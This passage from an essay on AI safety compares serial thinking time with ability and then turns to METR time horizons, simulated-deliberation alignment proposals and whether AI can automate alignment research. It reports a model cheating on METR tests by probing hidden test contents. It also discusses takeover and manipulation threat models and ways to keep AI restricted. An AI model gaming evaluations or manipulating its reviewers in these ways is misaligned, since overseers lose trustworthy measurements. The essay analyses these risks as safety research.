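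Los Alamos also gives us reason to be cautious about E. The whole Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. However fast the designers thought, they couldn't test a plutonium bomb until reactors had made the plutonium.

### Whether more time can replace more ability

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. He says a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human but vastly smarter.

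Speed corresponds to v in the formula, and a collective to p. Quality has no symbol because a smarter mind needs less thinking to do the same job and may find a route with fewer serial steps. If a mind can never think of the necessary concept, W is infinite, and no finite speed or number of copies is enough. Bostrom doubts that quantity can always make up for quality, and asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced a masterpiece that took a solitary genius to write.

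Ngo also asked Yudkowsky how much more slowly science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never built general AI. Ngo thought this should count against Yudkowsky's model, because it would be a surprising coincidence if humans were within 30 IQ points of being unable to do any more science.

Yudkowsky replied that humanity is the species that finds science barely possible. If less intelligence had been enough, people would have developed the internet with less intelligence and would be having the same conversation over it. Ngo thought this argument applied to civilisation rather than science. He said people could get better spears and ploughs by tinkering, but would never have got relativity that way. Yudkowsky accepted that the gap in intelligence between being barely smart enough for agriculture and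 barely smart enough for computers seems narrow. He added that earlier populations were smaller and worse fed, and that selection may have changed human minds over the last few thousand years.

Yudkowsky's reply explains why a species would start doing science soon after it became able to. It explains less well why building general AI should require nearly the same level of ability, because science includes thousands of problems that vary widely in difficulty. People who could solve only the easier ones would still make progress, and their results might make some of the harder ones easier.

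A rough calculation illustrates how much extra time might be needed to make up for lower intelligence. IQ tests are scaled so that about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone scored 30 points lower, about 1 in 3.5 million would, assuming that scores follow a bell curve that far out. A world of 8 billion people would then have about 2,300 such people instead of 11 million. If progress depended only on their number, 400 years of science would take nearly 2 million years. Real progress depends on many other people too, but at anything like this rate, it would be hard to distinguish from no progress at all.

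The problem is starker for the developers of an AI. Human ability varies, so even the duller civilisation would have a few very able people. Copies of one AI have much the same ability, so a million of them are little more likely than one to manage the hardest step, and if one can manage it, they all can.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky described science as having some very shallow steps, lots of medium ones and occasional very deep ones. He compared them to Lego blocks, all of which have to be available before anyone can assemble the whole. This suggests that extra shallow steps can't make up for a missing deep one. But he said that if only the least intelligent 10% of people had ever lived, it wasn't obvious whether they would have taken a long time to invent science or never invented it.

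The shallow system he imagined has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, or 600,000 shallow thoughts for each deep one. Suppose the deep thought is a sequence of shallow ones, with ten options at each step. If the system can recognise success only at the end, it can try every five-step sequence in under an hour, but trying every six-step sequence takes ten hours, and trying every twelve-step sequence takes more than 2,000 years. If it can check each step as it goes, it needs at most 120 shallow thoughts for all twelve steps, which takes less than a second.

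More shallow thinking can therefore replace deep thinking very well where the system can recognise partial progress, but hardly at all where it can't. A proof assistant gives frequent feedback by rejecting invalid steps immediately, though it doesn't show whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion. A new theory of how nanosystems fail might show no sign of being useful until most of it has been worked out.

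### What extra computation at answer time has bought

In 2021, there was no easy way to make a language model think longer. Yudkowsky told Ngo that you could run MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead in games, at a greater search depth, but you couldn't do this with GPT-3. He expected the first really dangerous AI to have some setting that could be turned up to make it more capable. In a later conversation, Ngo said he had become less confident that AI would scale so easily, because it was hard to give neural networks more computation while they run. Yudkowsky answered that this weakness makes such designs liable to be replaced, plausibly before general AI arrives.

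This prediction has held up well. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers and does better the longer it works. Most leading models now do something similar. The gains tend to follow the logarithm of the computation, so each further improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling.

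A better model can improve results far more than extra time does. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same puzzles at about $12 each, according to the test's organisers, who had estimated o3's cost at $4,500. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. A year later, a newer model solved five of six within the 4.5 hours allowed to human contestants. These are gains in something like what Bostrom calls quality, although developers measure them as savings in time and money.

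Running more copies also has limits. The 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys* gave a model repeated attempts at real programming tasks. The model solved 15.9% of them on the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. If every attempt at every task had had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the model had almost no chance on the remaining tasks, or perhaps their tests were faulty. Tests could recognise a correct solution to these tasks, but on problems without such a check, methods for choosing among the answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. If the copies vote and the model's most common answer is wrong, adding copies makes that answer more likely to win.

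Sometimes longer thinking makes an answer worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on simple questions that contained distracting details. For example, one question asked how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, but also included an irrelevant probability. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the probability. The researchers chose tasks to reveal this problem, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually hurts.

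The enzyme search of 2026 shows that people can now usefully apply much more computation to one problem. If all 950 or so agents ran for the full 21 hours, they used about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person works in ten years full-time, on something that would have taken an expert weeks or months. Three months of an expert's work is about 500 hours, so the agents used at least 40 hours for each hour the expert would have needed. That can still be well worthwhile, since the answer arrived the next day. But anyone who estimates the thinking a pivotal act needs by counting copies of an AI system would be badly wrong to count each copy as one researcher.

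### Very long simulated thought

Several proposals try to get the result of an extremely long deliberation without anyone waiting for it. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives an AI a goal by describing how somebody would work out what the goal should be. Roughly, the proposal mathematically defines a hypothetical person with a powerful computer and as much time to reflect as they need. This person eventually produces a number that scores the outcome, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. Christiano doesn't fix a length for the reflection, but he wants it to last until it can be expected to have settled.

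Christiano thought this was the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without any caveats, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution. A common objection is that people who spend a very long time in a strange environment may end up with strange values. Social pressure could also send a whole simulated society in a bad direction without anyone outside noticing.

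Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, also define a goal through hypothetical thought. A real person receives a large random file (a gigabyte, in one version), thinks for a day and sends back an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request to work out what the AI should value. Each hypothetical answer can become the next day's file, so a chain of one-day thinkers can continue until one declares the work finished. Leake and Persson write this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believe they have filled in most of the critical details.

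QACI sets no limit on the number of days, and a million of them would be about 2,700 years. But every new thinker starts with the same memories and can learn only from the file. The chain can also break on any day. If each day carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a ruinous accident, such as coffee spilled on the keyboard, a million-day chain would finish intact about once in 22,000 attempts. Leake suggests running a thousand slightly different versions of each day and combining the answers. This should protect against accidents like this, but it would help less against a persuasive bad idea that appeals to all thousand thinkers. Another objection is that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably pursues a goal written in mathematics.

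In both proposals, the long deliberation only defines what the AI should aim for, so nobody has to carry it out. The AI guesses as best it can where the deliberation would end and refines the guess later. The 2,700 years of thought mentioned in the goal therefore don't count towards W. The AI also isn't restricted in any ordinary sense. In a story Leake wrote to explain the plan, it takes over the world to get more computing power while it is still working out its goal.

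Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", comes closer to providing actual work. It is the tree from Hubinger's argument about myopic AI, in which each person consults others below them. The definition doesn't say how long each person thinks. Suppose each gets one day and can ask ten questions, and the tree has six levels below the person at the top. About 1.1 million people would then do 3,000 years of thinking in total, but the longest chain of people working one after another would take only seven working days. HCH therefore relies on the assumption that very little of hard thinking has to be done in sequence. Its critics doubt that people can divide a problem into one-day pieces if solving it requires somebody to spend years learning to see it differently.

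Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose asking a model that predicts text or images what a human research effort would produce. For example, the operators could show it a researcher starting a project and ask what would be on the researcher's desk a year later. They suggest that such a model could do any task that highly capable people could accomplish together under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, "say e.g. five years". A hundred people would do 500 researcher-years of work in that time. A hundred copies of a model running at 50 times human speed could do the same thinking in about five weeks. The five years are a rough guess at how far people can safely push the method. Hubinger and his co-authors hope this will be enough to align the next generation of models, but don't estimate how much work that would take.

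The main worry in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is that the model may predict that a hostile AI wrote the answer. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from excellent human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer in 2022. Asking for better research could likewise lead the model to predict an AI author. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 finished an article about the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it.

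Suppose the model assigns a 1-in-1,000 probability to there being a hidden superintelligence that would fake whatever the operators ask to see. If they ask for a result that humans have a 1-in-10 chance of producing, the hidden AI is the source about 1% of the time. If they ask for a result that humans have a one-in-a-million chance of producing, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the AI wrote it. This could be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, because a poor imitation of a manipulative AI might still manipulate somebody.

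A longer simulated effort makes a breakthrough by humans more plausible, but it also gives the simulated world more time to build a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that unless this can be avoided, the method works only if the future was likely to go well anyway. They consider asking the model about worlds in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue the work. Another option is to ask about an altered past in which other AIs are unlikely, which might allow very long simulated efforts. But if the model has information about what really happened, it may treat the altered past as fiction or as the product of tampering.

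The operators could also keep each simulation short and run many in parallel. They couldn't safely feed the result of one into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work. Without that chaining, they lose much of the serial thinking that the illustrative pivotal act needed. More runs also bring more risk. If each run has an independent 1% chance of containing a hostile AI's output, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63%. But if the runs are closely correlated, the risk may hardly grow, since either nearly all of them are dangerous or nearly none are.

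A predicted report dated five years from now also doesn't contain five years of thought unless the model does something equivalent to that thinking. Hubinger and colleagues expect that hard tasks will require the model to reason in steps and write down its intermediate results. They want those steps to be predictions of how a human would reason, so that the model doesn't start predicting an AI. But a human would divide the work into pieces that suit humans. The model may be bad at some of those pieces, and its own strengths may go unused. They regard this as a serious problem because it could make the safer method slower than competing methods.

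## Whether an AI can stay on course through long deliberation

A long research project requires the researcher to keep track of the problem from day to day. In September 2021, Ngo imagined an AI scientist that couldn't do this. Its developers have trained it on experiments that last a few hours or days, and it is very good at finding patterns in the results, but it forgets what it is doing if they run it for a week or a month. Ngo considered long-term memory one of the specific skills that a powerful reasoner may lack if training never rewards them.

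He considered the forgetting a safety feature, since an AI that loses track of its goals can't pursue them for long. But the same AI couldn't finish any part of a pivotal act that takes more than a few days of connected thought.

### Capping the attention window

Yudkowsky replied that a similar limit is one of the obvious tactics for performing a pivotal act with minimal danger. Developers would cap the AI's attention window, or how much earlier material it can take into account, and raise the cap slowly only until the AI could solve the problem. He didn't think all such tactics together would make the act safe. Ngo suggested that training alone could impose the limit if the AI practised only where a long attention span didn't help.

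A cap on how much past material an AI sees can fail if older information reaches it indirectly. Suppose an AI sees only the last day's material, but that material includes a report on the day before, which drew on an earlier report. A plan could then survive for months, although the AI never sees more than one day's material at a time. Yudkowsky warned about this in 2021, and developers now carry information forward on purpose by having their agents keep notes in files and summarise old text when the context window fills up.

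If only its training limits how long an AI can stay on course, it may also be able to do so for longer than it was trained to. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) but turned out to be able to use about 4,000. This factor of ten didn't surprise Ngo. He would have been a little surprised by a factor of 100, but Yudkowsky said he himself wouldn't be. If an AI trained to stay on course for one week generalized in the same way, it could do so for ten weeks with a factor of ten, or almost two years with a factor of 100.

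### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete come from METR, a research group that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people had needed. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

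A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. An AI might finish a two-hour task in five minutes, or remember a method that a human would have to work out, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that the AI sustained 16 hours of connected thought. OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, but that doesn't give it an 88-hour horizon either.

These horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that an AI fails in order to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper end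 of the range METR can measure, at roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026).

Later models have been even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is an extrapolation,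 so 16 hours is the safer starting point for calculations.

### The half-life model

It may seem odd that an AI could do a day's work but not two. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, offered an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in human time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom:

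success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life. If h is 16 hours, a 160-hour task lasts ten half-lives, and the AI has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the chance is about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷. The same AI would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that a long task consists of many steps that must all succeed, and that AI agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still did at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have predicted about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours, so the gap is much larger than he claimed. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, although Ord notes that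 mixing testers of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

### How well the model fits

The half-life model predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. METR's figures mostly show a bigger gap. Its original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a tenth. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of less than a fifth. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a ratio of about a quarter at most.

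An AI agent's chance of failing in the next hour falls as a task goes on, so its success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant half-life implies. An AI with a given 50% horizon does worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks, and probably better on long ones. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis replaced t/h in his formula, where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, with (t/h)^k. A k below 1 means that the chance of failure per hour declines during the task, and k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

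METR fits a different curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which gives about the ratio found for Opus 4.5 when β is 0.6. The table compares the three formulas for an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Formula | 80% horizon | Success at 160 hours | Success at 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 5.2 hours | 0.1% | practically zero |
| Ord's revised version, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 6% | about 1 in 300,000 |
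| METR's type of curve, β = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 20% | 5% |

Ord says the two later formulas fit the data about equally well, so a 50% horizon is of very little use for predicting how an AI will do on a task 100 times as long. The 5% success rate in the last row would be enough for some purposes if people could run the AI many times and recognise a success.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, which would be an encouraging sign that they notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have one of 64 hours. The AI's overall 50% horizon is then about 12 hours. At 120 hours it succeeds on nearly 14% of tasks, where a single 12-hour half-life would give 0.1%. The success rate is higher because nearly all the long tasks it completes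 are of the easier kind, not because it recovers from mistakes.

Zhao's alternative is to run the AI twice on the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because each case involves two hours of risk. If both runs succeed more often than that, the second hour of the longer task must be riskier than the first. Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. In METR's older data, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate, while in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

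These results rest on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data. One is that a long task is like a short one with more hours added, but each hour of a longer task may be harder. Still, the comparison removes most of the support for the idea that current agents become more reliable once they are under way.

### From two days to a year

A working year is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the time horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, until around the middle of 2028. It would take about four years at METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, but only two at the rate of about 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports for recent models. Reaching the thirty years of research used as an illustration earlier would take five more doublings.

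An AI also fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. If the half-life model were right, an AI that had to complete a year's work with 90% reliability would need a half-life of more than six years, which is almost three doublings beyond a one-year horizon.

Each doubling of the task length an AI can handle may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, each doubling of human time added a fairly steady amount of difficulty. This gives some support for extrapolating from recent models, though nobody knows whether the pattern continues up to tasks that take a year.

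AI could also speed up its own improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check these conclusions very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

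Results from ordinary work suggest shorter horizons than METR's tests do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Staff may also give better models harder or vaguer jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, the data are a good reason not to equate hours on METR's tasks with hours of real research.

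A further difficulty is that nobody knows how long an unsolved problem will take. METR can time a task only if somebody has finished it, and Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In open research, people spend much of their time on ideas that fail. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, told METR that most of their effort went into such ideas.

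METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed in this contest, so $10,000 should buy about 4%. AI agents that could spend up to $10,000 per run gained 1.5% at best, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), though newer models may do better. Timing in the contest shows whether an idea worked, and long deliberation about a pivotal act may lack such a check.

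### Checking the work along the way

All of these estimates assume that nobody checks the work until the end. Suppose people divide a 160-hour task into ten parts, each one half-life long, and can tell immediately whether each finished part is correct. The AI would need two attempts at each part on average, or about 320 hours of work. Without the checks, it would need about 1,024 attempts at the whole task, or more than 160,000 hours. If people could check every hour of work separately, the total would fall to about 167 hours.

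A checker that misses some mistakes is much less useful on a long task. The table shows how often the finished work contains no mistakes, assuming a 16-hour half-life, a check after every hour, and a new attempt whenever the checker finds a mistake.

| Mistakes the checker catches | 160-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 50% | 3% | practically zero |
| 90% | 49% | 0.01% |
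| 99% | 93% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

This greatly favours mathematics, because a proof assistant catches practically every invalid step, even in a proof of 17 million lines. Proving true lemmas that turn out to be useless takes the AI time but doesn't make the result wrong. Software is in between, because tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for.

Conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument about an AI's goals is sound, is probably near the top of the table. Experts disagree about which steps are mistakes, and a flaw may become visible only after much more has been built on it. A second copy of the AI will tend to miss the same errors as the first. In METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. If the best available reviewer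 catches half the errors, even the 160-hour task is very unlikely to succeed at this half-life.

The calculation also assumes that steps fail by chance. If an AI fails because it can't think of a concept it needs, more attempts won't help, and neither will extra copies.

### Coherence and restriction

Without a near-perfect checker, an AI that must think for a year has to keep itself on course. It needs a memory of what it has tried, a way to notice when it has gone wrong, and an aim that stays the same. But Ngo's forgetful scientist was supposed to be safe because it lacked these things. An AI that returns to its plan after a distraction may also return to it after its operators interrupt, which is close to Soares' worry about plans that overcome every obstacle. Raising the cap on attention until the AI can finish the job may therefore remove most of the safety the cap provided.

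How bad this is depends on why horizons grow. Ord noted that k had barely changed as models improved, and that longer horizons came from a lower failure rate at every stage of a task. If so, an AI might complete longer tasks mostly by making fewer mistakes, without becoming more attached to a goal. Kwa and colleagues, however, attributed the growth partly to agents adapting better to their mistakes. Zhao's argument weakens Ord's explanation, because the shape of the curve reflects both what happens within a task and differences between tasks.

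The models of 2026 give some reason for concern. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model showed a kind of persistence, because it kept pursuing a good score when the permitted route was difficult. These cases also suggest that frequent checks give an AI more opportunities to study the checker. But METR says its prompts may affect how often models cheat, and nobody has compared two models that differ only in how long they can stay on course.

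There is also evidence that people can keep an AI-assisted project on course themselves. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the work and that much of the speedup came from using AI as a research assistant. Employees with access to the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, and the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before. Still, a doubling is a large gain when humans choose the project's direction and keep track of its purpose.

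A restricted system could work as a real version of QACI's chain of one-day thinkers, with people checking each day's report before they give it to a fresh copy of the AI. A working year of thought would produce about 250 reports, and thirty years about 7,500. If each took an hour to check, a single reader would need almost four years, but a team of ten could finish in less than five months. Readers might still miss a plan spread thinly over hundreds of reports, and the critics' doubts about dividing hard problems into one-day pieces apply here as they do to HCH. The developers would also feel the pressure Branwen described to stop waiting for humans. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" at Anthropic.

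## Alignment research as the act

Alignment research is the job people most often propose for an AI that only answers questions. Ngo suggested it as a pivotal act when he and Yudkowsky discussed the subject in 2021. The AI would write research, and people would read it and decide what to use. The AI wouldn't have to control anything or design a machine.

### Ngo's proposal and the circularity objection

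Ngo thought there was probably a large gap between human intelligence and the level at which an AI's problem-solving becomes deep enough for it to decide to take over the world. He thought an AI in that gap, trained mainly to understand things, could answer questions fairly safely, including questions about alignment. He saw this as solving intellectual problems, which seemed less dangerous to him than achieving outcomes in the world.

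Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, however its programmers describe the task in code comments. Alignment research would also involve AI design and human psychology, the two subjects he considered more dangerous than nanosystems. An AI could presumably use its knowledge of AI design to build a stronger successor and its knowledge of psychology to manipulate whoever reads its reports. He thought a shallow system might be able to produce a machine-checkable proof, but he saw no significant overlap between that task and helping with alignment.

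He added that such work would require "extreme levels of alignment", so anyone who could safely get it from an AI should first use a less demanding alignment method to perform some other pivotal act. The proposal therefore looks circular, because people would have to solve most of alignment before they could trust an AI to solve it.

One possible solution is to proceed in small steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps people establish that the next, slightly more capable one isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. People have to assess only the first generation without AI help, and it may be weak enough for them to do so. But every later assessment depends on the earlier ones. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about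 90%.

The other solution is to check the AI's work so well that its motives don't matter, as people can with a formal proof. If alignment research could be checked this way, even an untrustworthy AI could do it. So the dispute depends largely on whether people can judge research they couldn't have produced. The Scientist AI proposal also acknowledges this difficulty.

### Christiano and Wentworth on checking

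Christiano thinks people can usually check work they couldn't have produced themselves. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) says that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field of research and development. For example, an engineer who could never have invented a better battery can still charge it and measure how long it lasts.

He also expects AI to become useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. At first, AIs will make small contributions by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so the company may already be near that point, and people can begin to test his prediction.

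Christiano weakens his own case somewhat in his list of agreements with Yudkowsky. He accepts that people usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. People will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. Checking is easy in most engineering partly because failures show up whether or not anyone understands them, as when a bad battery goes flat. Christiano still thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments, such as creating small versions of alignment failures.

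The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the opposite view. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular. The expert tries to explain the problem, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

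Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment will mostly be in the client's position, because they don't know what they need or which requests make sense. Most proposals for automating the work try to make the AI a better expert, which doesn't address this problem. In his example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers examine the model's internals and correctly report that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, since it is only predicting what text would follow the question. Their boss trusts the answer, even though the answer is unrelated to whether the plan is good.

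Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one. He is worried that nobody in the story notices a mistake, so nobody tries to fix it. Better interfaces could prevent some errors. He recounts how pilots who meant to move the flaps kept retracting the landing gear because the levers were identical, until designers put a little rubber wheel on one. But a designer has to know which mistakes to expect. Wentworth would rather the clients became better experts themselves, and he thinks even incomplete understanding would help.

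A reviewer of the post objected that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer thought that outsourcing might achieve something if people took one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. Wentworth considers the difficulty of verifying solutions his main disagreement with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he guesses that if he came to believe that verification is generally easy, he would agree with Christiano about most other things.

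Checking solutions can be much easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 solutions, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept nine in ten of the sound ones and one in ten of the unsound ones. They end up with 9 sound solutions and 99 unsound ones, so an approved solution has only a 1-in-12 chance of being sound. To raise that to 90%, they would have to accept only about one in 1,000 unsound solutions.

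AI makes this harder because it can produce proposals with little effort. Bowkis and colleagues add that if developers train an AI to win reviewers' approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They also expect mistakes that a human wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

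### A proof, an experiment and an argument

Christiano's position is strongest when the output is a machine-checkable proof, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Wentworth's ignorant client could still choose the wrong theorem to prove. Nobody has defined an AI that won't betray its users as exactly as mathematicians have defined a prime number. For example, a proof that a model refuses every request on a list wouldn't show that it refuses the same requests in different words.

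An experiment is less clear-cut. Suppose an AI proposes a training method to make models more honest. People who would never have thought of the method can apply it and see whether the model lies less often in a test. But the model may have learned to recognise the test, or it may be honest only where lying gains it little. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI a chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. So they can check the test score fairly easily, but they have to use their judgement to decide whether it is evidence of how a much more capable model would behave.

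The third case is a conceptual argument, for example that a future superintelligence will stay honest because lying never earned it a reward during training. No experiment can test this directly until the superintelligence exists. Bowkis and colleagues call such work hard to supervise, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. They compare it with 19th-century physicists' belief in the aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. People who deploy a dangerous AI because of a bad argument may not have that much time to correct their mistake.

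Experts also seem to disagree often about research they can produce themselves. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since reviewers disagree about a paper's importance as well as its correctness, and a supposed solution to alignment would get far more attention than a conference submission.

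People also have to combine many results. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the odds start even and the papers are independent, the odds end up at about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten papers rely on one theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is still about 5%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions like this, and each paper could be flawless given its assumptions.

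The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using the easier kinds of research to improve people's judgement of the harder ones. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes that AIs doing such work could then test and improve ways of evaluating other alignment research. One candidate is debate, in which two AIs attack each other's claims in front of a human judge. Researchers could try it on questions that experts can answer but the judge can't answer alone, and measure how often the judge gets them right. Bowkis and colleagues also propose such tests. They seem a good way to find out how much assistance helps the judge, but they can't directly measure performance on questions that the experts can't answer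 either.

### What automated researchers have done

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it, from running experiments and from directly making a particular AI more aligned. It classes benchmark design as conceptual, although this is often the hardest part of experimental work.

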